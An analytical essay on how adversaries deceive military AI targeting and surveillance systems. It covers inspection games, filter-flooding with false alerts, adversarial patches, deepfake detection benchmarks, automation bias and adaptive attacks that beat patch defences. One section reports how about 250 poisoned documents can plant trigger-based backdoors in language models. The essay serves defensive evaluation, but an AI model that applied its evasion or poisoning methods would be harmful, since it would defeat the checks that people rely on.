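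Checking 80 percent of recommendations is unrealistic for a system that makes 1,000 an hour, because at half an hour per check it would keep 400 analysts constantly busy. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, against an opponent who can count the inspector's visits. When the inspections run out, the opponent can cheat freely, so the inspector has to hold some back. With one inspection for two days, and a penalty as large as the reward for cheating, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability one-third and otherwise wait for the second. Similarly, a headquarters that uses up its analysts' time in the morning leaves the afternoon unprotected.

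*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses a game in which an inspection catches a violator only some of the time. With the payoffs above, the necessary checking rate rises from 80 to 89 percent if checks expose only nine deceptions in ten. If they expose fewer than eight in ten, the adversary still gains by deceiving even when the commander checks everything.

The game also assumes that the enemy loses something when caught. An enemy who leaves a cheap inflatable in a field may lose almost nothing, in which case only constant checking removes the incentive to deceive. The game also treats each decision as separate and equally important, but an enemy may send honest signals for months to build trust and then deceive once, when it matters most. If that one deception were worth 10,000 points to the enemy instead of 100, the commander would have to check 99.8 percent of the time. This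 favors checking every major decision and saving random checks for routine ones.

### Deception that leaks evidence

A filter can greatly reduce the number of checks needed to deter deception. Suppose it flags 90 percent of deceptions and 1 percent of honest inputs, and the commander checks every alert and nothing else. With the same payoffs and a perfect check, the enemy loses an average of 12.5 points per deception (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 25 = −12.5). The commander can therefore deter deception by checking about 1 percent of decisions instead of 80 percent. However, once the enemy is deterred, every alert is false, and the commander must keep checking alerts to maintain deterrence. A commander who checks only when it seems worthwhile will face some deception, but only about 0.06 percent of the time. At that rate, 5 percent of alerts are correct, which is just enough to justify a check.

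Researchers study this more generally with signalling games. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, such as whether a site is a real headquarters or a dummy. The sender chooses a message, for example by making the site look busy or quiet, and the receiver decides what to believe and how to act. In the standard version, lying produces no evidence that the receiver could detect. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sometimes gives a warning when the sender lies and occasionally when the sender is honest.

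In this model, a detector encourages honesty if the share of lies it catches is higher than the share of honest messages it correctly passes. A more cautious detector encourages lying. Encouraging honesty does not necessarily help the receiver, because if the receiver knows that the sender usually lies, a lie is almost as informative as the truth. In the numerical examples, the receiver did as well with a sensitive detector as with an equally accurate cautious one, and did best with a detector that made both kinds of error at the same rate.

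The detector mattered only when the receiver was uncertain. In one example, it caught 90 percent of lies and flagged 30 percent of honest messages. At those rates, a receiver who thought either of the two possibilities was less than about 9 percent likely should have ignored the warnings. An enemy who has already convinced a commander has therefore made the filter less useful.

The sender sometimes benefited from a more accurate detector. Better detection reduces the receiver's overall losses from mistakes, but it can shift the remaining mistakes towards the cases that matter most to the sender.

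These results depend on the assumption, explicit in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), that neither player can change the detector's error rates. The sender knows that the detector exists and how accurate it is, but can't design a lie that the detector is less likely to catch. An informed adversary will try to design such lies.

Suppose the enemy finds deceptions that the filter catches only half the time. Even if the commander checks every alert, the enemy now gains an average of 37.5 points per deception (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 25). To deter the enemy, the commander must again check 80 percent of deceptions. The alerts cover 50 percent, so the commander would also have to check 60 percent of everything the filter had passed. The remaining protection therefore depends on how often the filter catches deceptions designed to beat it, and estimating that rate requires tests against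 adaptive attackers. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) describes detection games closer to this situation, in which the defender decides where to place sensors and the attacker responds with a stealthy attack.

### Alarms that the enemy provokes

An enemy can also exploit a filter by making it flag honest inputs. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggest that an enemy might add signs of forgery to its own genuine signals, so that its opponents cannot learn what real ones look like. For this to work, the enemy only has to make its opponents doubt a true story, without convincing them of anything false.

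An adversary can defeat a circuit-breaker by provoking so many false alerts that ignoring it becomes rational. In the earlier example, about 8 percent of the 11 alerts an hour were right, enough to justify pausing a strike on a bunker. If the adversary provokes 50 more alerts an hour on sound recommendations, only 1.5 percent will be right, which is below the 2 percent threshold for that strike. A commander who follows the threshold will then stop pausing for the bunker, even when the alert is correct, while one who keeps pausing will delay about 60 decisions an hour.

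The alarms also take up the operator's attention. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an attacker who hides real attacks among many feints. Each alert reveals some features of the attack but not whether it is real. Because the operator judges more accurately with more time and new alerts interrupt the work, software can highlight only some alerts, such as every second or third, and leave the rest uninspected.

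In their simulations, the risk was lowest when the operator deliberately ignored some alerts. An invented example shows why. Suppose an alert arrives every 5 minutes, and an operator who spends 5 minutes on each recognises 20 percent of the real attacks. With 15 minutes per alert, the operator inspects only a third of the attacks but recognises 90 percent of those, or 30 percent overall. With 30 minutes per alert, the operator inspects only a sixth of the attacks and recognises 95 percent of those, or 16 percent overall.

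In this model the attacker does not respond to the highlighting. A real enemy might work out which alerts go uninspected. If a headquarters always checks one type of alert first, for example, an enemy can provoke that type and hide the real deception behind another. The software should therefore choose at random which alerts go uninspected. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) deals with a similar problem in auditing access to databases, where the auditor can inspect only a few alerts and potential violators adapt to the auditor's priorities.

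The threat of deception burdens even a commander who handles every alert well. Geist and Blumenthal expect forces that know they may be deceived to devote more resources to vigilance and to tire from staying ready. They also expect rivals to have more trouble building trust, even when their attempts are honest, because neither side can rule out a trick.

### Secrecy, random checks and the cost of deceiving

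Keeping a filter's thresholds and sensors secret makes it harder for an adversary to design a deception that passes, but the secret may be hard to keep. More than 100,000 people use Maven, and an enemy can learn something by watching which decoys attract fire. Protection that depends on secrecy may also disappear without the defender noticing.

Keeping checks secret can backfire. Suppose a commander checks 80 percent of decisions, but the enemy thinks the rate is 50 percent and so deceives every time. The commander loses 4 points per decision to checking and another 20 to the deceptions that get through, for a total of 24. If the commander had convincingly announced a rate just above 80 percent, the total would have been about 4. A force should therefore let the enemy know that it checks often, but hide which cases it will check and which sensors it will use.

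Random checks need much less secrecy. An enemy who knows the whole procedure, including the checking rate, still can't know which decision the commander will check next. The main drawback of random checks is the amount of work they take, especially when the filter is weak. They also catch only what the check can reveal.

Making deception more burdensome for the enemy reduces it even if the enemy knows everything about the filter. Pawlick and colleagues cite an economic model by Navin Kartik in which the sender loses something by lying, and the amount of deception depends on how much. In the checking game, if the enemy loses 25 points preparing each deception, whether or not the commander catches it, the checking rate needed to deter deception falls from 80 to 60 percent. At 100 points, deception is not worthwhile even without checks.

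Extra sensors are one way to make deception less rewarding. An enemy who wants to avoid any disagreement among five sensors has to fool all of them. If fooling each one takes 20 points off the enemy's payoff, fooling all five takes off 100, which cancels the whole gain from the deception. This works only if each sensor takes a separate effort to fool, so five cameras would add little, while a camera, a radar and a heat sensor might add a lot.

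AI is making some kinds of deception easier. Geist and Blumenthal note that machine learning can generate realistic sensor signatures of military targets. They think the side that hides has the advantage, because it has complete data on its own forces while its opponent works from noisy and possibly false data. Defenders should therefore favour evidence that is still hard to fake, such as the movement of large numbers of real vehicles. Even this can mislead if the enemy is willing to use real resources for deception, as the Allies were when they sent aircraft and bombs to Calais that they could have used over Normandy.

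## Laboratory tests of automated detectors

The checking game is useful to a commander only if somebody has measured the filter's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Researchers can measure both in a laboratory because they know which inputs are fake. The earlier examples assumed a filter that catches 90 percent of deceptions and flags 1 percent of honest inputs. Published tests give some idea of how realistic those rates are.

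Many of these tests report a different figure, the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen honest input. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a high AUC can still be useless for alerts. Suppose it scores 5 percent of honest inputs above every fake and the rest below every fake. Its AUC is 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent it catches no fakes.

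### Patches that hide a vehicle

An adversarial patch is a pattern designed to make image-recognition software miss or mislabel an object. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked whether an enemy could use such methods in war. They studied only attempts to hide real objects and left decoys to future work.

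The first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know about a network to fool it. The network sorted small photographs into ten classes with 73 percent accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about it could cut this to 8 percent by altering the pixels. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data had to practise on a substitute network they had built, but still cut accuracy to 18 percent. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, though a larger military network might give a different result.

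The attack was much harder to carry out outdoors. The researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet and ran the video through three vehicle-detection models. They designed patches with full knowledge of the models. When added digitally, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. Printed patches confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields to fool distant surveillance aircraft.

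They also calculated that a patch that worked in 99 percent of video frames would still expose the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes the failures are spread evenly, but a patch might work for a minute while the camera holds one angle, then fail when the angle changes.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that these attacks pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies, partly because ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. That conclusion is less reassuring for small drones, which often fly low enough for their cameras to pick up a printed pattern. In *ARMOR* (2026), which also tested the detection of vehicles from above, a physical patch was nearly as effective as a digital one. It cut an undefended model's confidence to 0.01. Confidence was 0.38 for a model with ordinary extra training and 0.75 for one trained with the paper's own method. That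 method performed poorly on images with motion blur, which was missing from its training images. The tests used a small site, so they don't contradict RAND's finding about altitude. They also measured the model's confidence that a vehicle was present, not how often a filter would raise a false alarm.

### Radar and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar makes images from radar echoes, so it works at night and through some vegetation. Researchers have long tested target-recognition software on MSTAR, a public US Air Force collection of cropped radar images showing ten types of vehicle, each centred in the frame. Published networks classify more than 99 percent of the images correctly. But *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of this work, warns that the training and test images have related backgrounds. A network can therefore score well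 partly by recognising the field around a tank. Researchers also know the test images in advance and can tune their methods to them. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) offers a harder collection, with vehicles that are off-centre or partly hidden.

Zhang and colleagues used an existing data set that places the MSTAR vehicles in larger scenes, so their software had to find each vehicle as well as name it. On a scale where 100 is perfect, their model scored 57 before any deception. Simulated metal reflectors on the vehicles cut the score to 32, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56. The researchers point out that reflectors show up brightly on radar and may attract attention to whatever they are meant to hide.

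The test ended before the enemy could respond to the retrained model. More recent attacks are designed to account for physical limits. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes one that resembles electronic jamming, but it has not yet been used outside the laboratory.

RAND also tested software that identifies speakers. The software named the right person in 82 percent of Mandarin recordings on average, and in 70 percent after a sophisticated attack that listeners could not hear. A cruder change to the recordings cut accuracy to 32 percent. The crude changes stood out in a statistical comparison of the recordings, so a filter could probably flag them. The sophisticated attack was much harder to spot, but the researchers could not use it reliably over the air. They note that a later method has worked over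 the air, though mostly in quiet rooms.

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors but warn against relying on a simple majority vote, because several sensors can fail together. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across an Arizona road in 2018. The car had a laser scanner, a radar and a camera. Its software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never worked out that she was crossing its path. A military system should keep tracking an object even when its classification is in doubt.

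### What GARD left behind

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, created a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) on the premise that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's *GARD* lists four products that the programme made public. Armory is a virtual testbed for defences, and researchers can alter its scenarios to see whether a defence keeps working (DARPA, 2021). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox supplies attacks and defences. APRICOT is a collection of images for testing defences against physical patches, and a set of "test dummies" from Google represents common approaches to building defences.

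In March 2024 Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against both physical patches and digital noise, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. It requested $10 million for GARD for 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. Neither Turek's remarks nor DARPA's summary gives a hit rate, so GARD's clearest public contribution is a better way to test defences. A separate programme, Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, aimed to identify the tools behind an attack, according to *RED* (2022), a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Identifying those tools could help analysts link several fakes to one enemy plan.

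### Unfamiliar objects and decoys

Developers usually train target-recognition software on a fixed list of objects. Safaei and VS (2022) note in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that such software handles other objects poorly, and report that their add-on for rejecting unknown objects outperformed many earlier methods. But Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) in *RS-OOD* consider existing methods and tests for detecting unfamiliar inputs poorly suited to overhead images, where data are scarce and scenes vary widely in scale and appearance.

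In a radar image test in *GEPC* (2026), the detector treats empty sea as normal and any patch containing a ship as unfamiliar. Such a detector could help a navy find ships, but the test doesn't show whether it can tell a warship from a dummy.

A useful test of software that detects inflatable launchers would record real launchers and inflatable copies the software had never seen, using several sensors, and report the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Public tests of this kind seem to be scarce. An armed force that has such results has good reason to keep them secret, since they would show the enemy which decoys work.

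### Fake satellite images

There is more public data on satellite images that AI has generated or altered, but a large collection can still lack variety. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) trained detectors on about 134,000 satellite images from two collections. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) criticise both collections for using a single type of generator and a single source of real images. A detector trained on real images from one source can learn to recognise that source's camera or file compression, and may then label a real photograph from another satellite as fake.

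Arndt and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, built a collection of 18,410 images from six real sources and eight generators, plus real images with parts copied, replaced or repainted. They reserved some sources and generators for testing. Detectors trained on much larger collections did far worse on this one, while detectors trained on it did better on other collections. The fakes were fixed in advance, so these results measure how well a detector handles new material, but not how well it handles an opponent who is trying to beat it.

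*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) describes a useful check on any such test set. The check fits a very simple classifier to features from a general-purpose network not trained to find fakes. If the classifier does well, detectors can score highly on the test without any forensic ability.

### Synthetic media outside the standard tests

Detectors of AI-generated media do much worse on what people share online than on standard test sets. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or a free checking service had flagged as suspicious. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Compared with earlier tests, the average AUC of freely available detectors fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Some of this drop is probably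 due to the choice of material, since people tend to ask for help with items they can't judge themselves.

Newer evaluations have found similar drops. The table gives the range across the detectors in each study.

| Study | Detectors | AUC on older test sets | AUC on newer material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | 9 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.43–0.63 |
| Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 7 | 0.68–0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
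| Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26* | 9 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.44–0.70 |
| von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile* | 12 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.42–0.62 |

Only the first of these studies used fakes that were already circulating. Shykula and colleagues used seven recent video models to generate 2,420 videos of people speaking in public, and compared them with 271 real ones. The detectors had been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. People also did poorly, recognising 52.6 percent of the fakes and wrongly calling 24 percent of the real videos fake, so a person's verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

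Liang and colleagues ran the test closest to war reporting. They took 1,830 clips of real wars, disasters and other crises and had nine video generators continue the story from the first frame, producing 16,056 fakes. A forger could do the same with a real photograph of a town, so its streets and buildings would look right. Language models trained specially for the task caught an average of 46 percent of the fakes, but 1.4 percent after the researchers simulated what happens to a video as people share it on social media. This drop matters to intelligence officers because they often see a video only after others have shared it.

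Neither study used fakes designed to beat a detector. Generators improve for other reasons, and detectors trained on older ones are less accurate on the new output. *DailyBench* (2026) found the same with still images, where detectors were more accurate on images from some older generators than on those from several newer ones.

Von Stryk and Keuper report hit rates at fixed false-alarm rates, which are more useful to a commander. On a recent mix of real and generated images, the best of their twelve detectors caught 3.8 percent of fakes at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and 13.5 percent at a rate of 5 percent. At the 1 percent rate, its likelihood ratio is 3.8, compared with 90 for the filter in the earlier examples. If one input in 1,000 is fake, an alert at that setting would raise the chance that the input is fake from 0.1 to 0.4 percent.

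The researchers also tested the detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photographs. A detector called UnivFD flagged 0.2 percent of them as fake when its threshold was set using older fakes, and 39 percent when it was set using modern ones. The older threshold lets through nearly all modern fakes. A supplier could therefore quote a low false-alarm rate and a high hit rate, even though no single threshold achieves both on current images. Most of the phones were old models. Newer phones use more AI processing, so their photographs might give different results.

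Training on recent material improves detectors. After Chandra and colleagues retrained the freely available detectors on part of their collection, the best correctly classified 75 percent of videos and 86 percent of audio recordings. The best commercial products did slightly better, at 78 and 89 percent, and correctly classified 82 percent of images. The audio figures may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some recordings.

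The collection includes only videos and images with realistic faces, but a forged video of a missile launcher may not contain a face. Even after retraining, detectors were about 35 percent less accurate on videos in which someone had altered an object, a place or a body instead of a face.

### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning can give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, which would make large models difficult to poison.

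In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to compromise. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training.

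If every document had 1,000 tokens, the largest training set would contain 260 million documents, about one in a million of them poisoned. A filter with a 90 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag 225 poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones. Nobody could check them all, but the developer could discard them and lose only 1 percent of the data. False alarms therefore do much less harm here than in targeting, where each one may delay a strike.

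The hit rate is a bigger problem. An attacker who knows that the filter catches 90 percent of malicious documents can publish 2,500 instead of 250 and expect 250 to get through. The filter then makes the attack ten times as much work, which may not stop a state. An attacker who learns to write documents that always pass still needs only 250.

A single forged report can mislead a system that looks up reports while answering a question, if the search ranks that report first. The threshold of 250 therefore does not apply to such a system. Discarding every suspicious report would also be dangerous, because one of them might be a true warning of an attack. The low-trust labels described earlier would keep such a report visible.

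A convincing test of a document filter would include poisoned documents written to get past it and would measure how many honest reports it flags. Wan and colleagues tested warnings about fabricated evidence, but their test does not meet this standard because the reported results cover only false claims. The 250-document paper calls for more research on defences. GARD's toolbox includes poisoning attacks that developers could use in such tests.

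### When the attacker adapts

In a test against a fixed attack, researchers choose the fakes first and then count how many the filter catches. A real enemy can try many versions and use one that passes. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of patches, and the enemy tries 60 different patches on a copy of it. If the results are independent, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one gets through. The enemy then uses that patch every time, and the filter catches none of them despite its measured hit rate. Software can search far more efficiently than this. The enemy may not even need a copy of the filter, since attacks designed on a substitute worked well in RAND's first experiment.

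In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of attack. They used 94 types of patch to hide people from 11 detection models. Each defence was designed to find the patch and remove its effect so that the model could detect the person. With no defence, the models averaged 31 out of a perfect 100. The researchers then let attackers design new patches with full knowledge of some of the defences.

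| Defence | Average score, fixed patches | Worst score, fixed patches | When attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 77 | 56 | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76 | 41 | Largely unaffected |
| SAC | 61 | 21 | Easily bypassed |
| DIFFender | 56 | 12 | Less affected than NutNet |

Scores against fixed patches don't predict which defences will work against attackers who adapt. NutNet had the best average score. DIFFender had the worst of these four, but its performance fell less when attackers adapted. DIFFender includes random steps, which make it harder for attackers to work out how to change a patch. PAD relies on a large, complex model that is hard for attackers to analyse. Either advantage might disappear if someone developed a better method of attack.

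Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, look for properties that a patch needs in order to work. An attacker who removes those properties to avoid detection also weakens the patch. This approach seems the most promising to me because it would also work for other deceptions. A filter that checks for a feature every decoy needs, or for a feature of the real target that is impractical to copy, is harder to evade than one trained to recognise earlier decoys.

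Robust defences can be slow or less accurate. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so one copy would need about 15 minutes to process one second of ordinary video. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches. Two "certified" defences come with a mathematical guarantee that holds however the attacker adapts, as long as the patches stay within a set number and size. In one test with a single patch, they scored about 69, compared with 87 for the best defences without a guarantee.

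Training on more varied attacks can help, though not reliably. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, its score against a patch type outside the training data rose from 4 to 71. Another defence's score rose only from 18 to 22.

The best measure of a defence also depends on its use. A defence called NAPGuard was best at locating patches, but another, NutNet, was better at stopping attacks from succeeding. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging defences by whether the software can recognise the object again. For a deception alert, locating the patch may be enough, since a person can then examine the image.

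Few of the other tests described here let an attacker adapt to the detector, so their scores are better read as upper limits on protection against an informed adversary, especially since *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that deliberate alterations can defeat image detectors that otherwise perform well. An armed force buying a filter should ask for its hit rate after a skilled team with full knowledge of the filter has spent a few weeks trying to beat it.

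### From a test set to a headquarters

Even an accurate test score can change greatly in use if the share of fakes changes. When the best commercial image detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* called an image fake, it was right 99 percent of the time, and it caught 71 percent of the fakes. Another detector called almost every image fake and was right 63 percent of the time, so about 63 percent of the collection must have been fake. These figures imply that the commercial detector flagged about 1.2 percent of real images. At the same rates, if only one image in 1,000 were fake, about 6 percent of its alerts would be right. Testers can't know in advance what mix of real and fake inputs an enemy will send.

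Test sets that label each item as real or fake also leave out deception that uses real events, such as the Allied flights over Calais. Three fakes from one enemy plan would count as three separate items, so the results would not show whether a system could connect them.

These scores also do not measure how a commander would respond to an alert. An officer may see it too late, dismiss it because earlier ones were wrong, or trust a false report more because no alert appeared. A more accurate detector might do harm if officers stopped looking for deception themselves. Measuring these effects requires tests with people who have to make decisions, and eventually field tests against an opponent, as in DARPA's later SABER programme.

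## Experiments on how people respond to alerts

For decades, psychologists have studied how people respond to warning systems, mostly by testing students, pilots and online volunteers. Only one of the experiments described here set out to test military participants, and none involved alerts about an enemy's deception.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. An officer complies with the system by pausing a strike when an alert appears, and relies on it by approving a strike when none appears. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because people learn that alerts are often wrong. Misses mainly reduce reliance, because people learn that deception can occur without an alert, so they go back to checking for themselves.

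An invented example shows how ignoring alerts and becoming careless without them can combine. Suppose officers without a filter catch 30 of every 100 deceptions. They then get a filter that flags 50 of the 100, and they heed half of its alerts, so they catch 25. If they examine the 50 unflagged deceptions as carefully as before, they catch another 15, for a total of 40. If the lack of an alert makes them careless and they catch only 5 of the unflagged deceptions, the total is 30, the same as without the filter.

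In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer had students look for a visual signal with the help of a yes-or-no warning whose accuracy varied. The students partly adjusted to its accuracy but kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Such warnings were hardest to ignore when the display merged them with the data the students had to judge. An alert drawn onto the image of a suspected launcher would therefore probably get more attention than one in a separate window, whether or not it was correct.

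Compliance seems to depend mostly on how often alarms are right. Reliance depends on how often the system is right when it gives no alarm, but false alarms seem to affect it too, so the two responses are not fully independent.

### Crying wolf

When most alarms are false, people may respond slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue or the "cry wolf" effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they responded to about half the alarms when half were true.

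This habit would be disastrous with a deception filter. In the earlier example, only about 8 percent of alerts were right, but every alert still justified pausing a bunker strike. Officers who responded to a random 8 percent of alerts would ignore about 92 percent of the deceptions the filter caught.

Reducing false alarms does not always help, however, if it also increases misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but did better at the flying task. A system with four false alarms for each miss improved both their accuracy and their flying, and the researchers concluded that miss-prone alerts were more harmful. A deception filter may be far outside the range they tested,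 since the one in the earlier example raises about 100 false alarms for every deception it misses.

Experienced staff may also cope better than students. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined records of 495 collision warnings to US air traffic controllers, 45 percent of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. They had often redirected the aircraft before the alert. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and judge the danger for themselves, which probably protects them from alarm fatigue. An officer looking at a clear image of a convincing decoy can't tell from the image whether a deception warning is true.

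### The 70 percent figure

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled 20 studies to find how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to help. On average, people did worse with an aid than without one when the aid was right less than about 70 percent of the time. Accuracy mattered most when people were busy, apparently because they depended on the aid to keep up with their other tasks.

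Designers often quote this figure, but it is hard to apply to deception alerts. If one recommendation in 1,000 rests on a deception, a filter that never raises an alert is right 99.9 percent of the time. The filter in the earlier example is right 99 percent of the time, even though 92 percent of its alerts are false. A supplier could truthfully say that either filter is well above the 70 percent threshold.

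When the US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed the research on reliability to decide how accurate its conflict-warning software needed to be, it also found that the software's accuracy could look very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. A buyer should therefore ask for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, along with the base rate in the test.

Even an aid that is right well over 70 percent of the time may help people less than it should. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, with advice from an aid whose sensitivity, d′, was 3. Its evidence for "signal" and "no signal" therefore lay three standard deviations apart. If both were equally common, such an aid could be right about 93 percent of the time on its own. Teams of one person and the aid performed close to the least efficient ways of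 combining two opinions that the researchers had modelled. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

### Yes-or-no and graded alerts

A graded alert shows how likely a problem is, while a yes-or-no alert shows only that a score has crossed a threshold. In theory, grading should help a great deal because it lets people see how strong the evidence is.

Experiments on alerts that show how likely a signal is have had mixed results. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) gave people a tracking task and a number-monitoring task, with alarms that used colours or spoken phrases to show likelihood. These alarms could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels of alert over two, and called for more research on likelihood alerts. The aid in the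 signal-detection benchmark also gave an estimate of its certainty with each answer, and people still made poor use of the aid.

Grading alerts probably has few drawbacks, and it lets commanders set different thresholds for different decisions. Software could apply those thresholds automatically, so officers would not have to interpret a percentage correctly under fire to benefit.

### Wrong advice in a military task

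When an enemy deceives a decision support system, the officer often gets a wrong recommendation and no alert. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers.

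Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by features such as its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which the researchers randomly made right or wrong. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of these rounds.

With AI advice, the predicted switching rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People who got every practice question wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right. Describing an AI as extensively tested rather than still undergoing tests changed the switching rate by only about 2 percentage points. Switching is sensible when the advice is right, so these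 figures measure willingness to defer, which is not always an error.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, an estimated 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of civilians switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch if the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). The description made little difference to the matched civilians.

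Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and none had commanded troops in war.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That would be a serious problem, but the figure probably overstates distrust because it seems to include people who were already right and had nothing to change. The number of trials behind it closely matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

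The experiment also did not test reliance, because participants never had to notice a problem that the AI had failed to mention. A research review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, reports that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. After a filter has worked well for months, officers may therefore be less likely to notice a deception that it misses.

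### Accepting AI answers unchecked

Recent experiments with chatbots found much more deference than the aircraft task did. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". In its first study, 359 civilians attempted seven reasoning problems that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others.

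People without the AI got 46 percent of the answers right. Those with access got 71 percent right when the AI was correct and 32 percent when it was wrong. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 percent of the time. Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

These results are closer than the cadets' to the 60 to 80 percent that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite for how often people in high-stakes settings accept wrong automated recommendations. The tasks differ in many ways, but the timing of the advice may be especially important. In the aircraft experiments, everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the AI first and never form a view of their own. Analysts who open a ranked list of targets are in much the same position as Shaw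 and Nave's participants.

AI advice also discourages people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people, again not a military sample. The researchers asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

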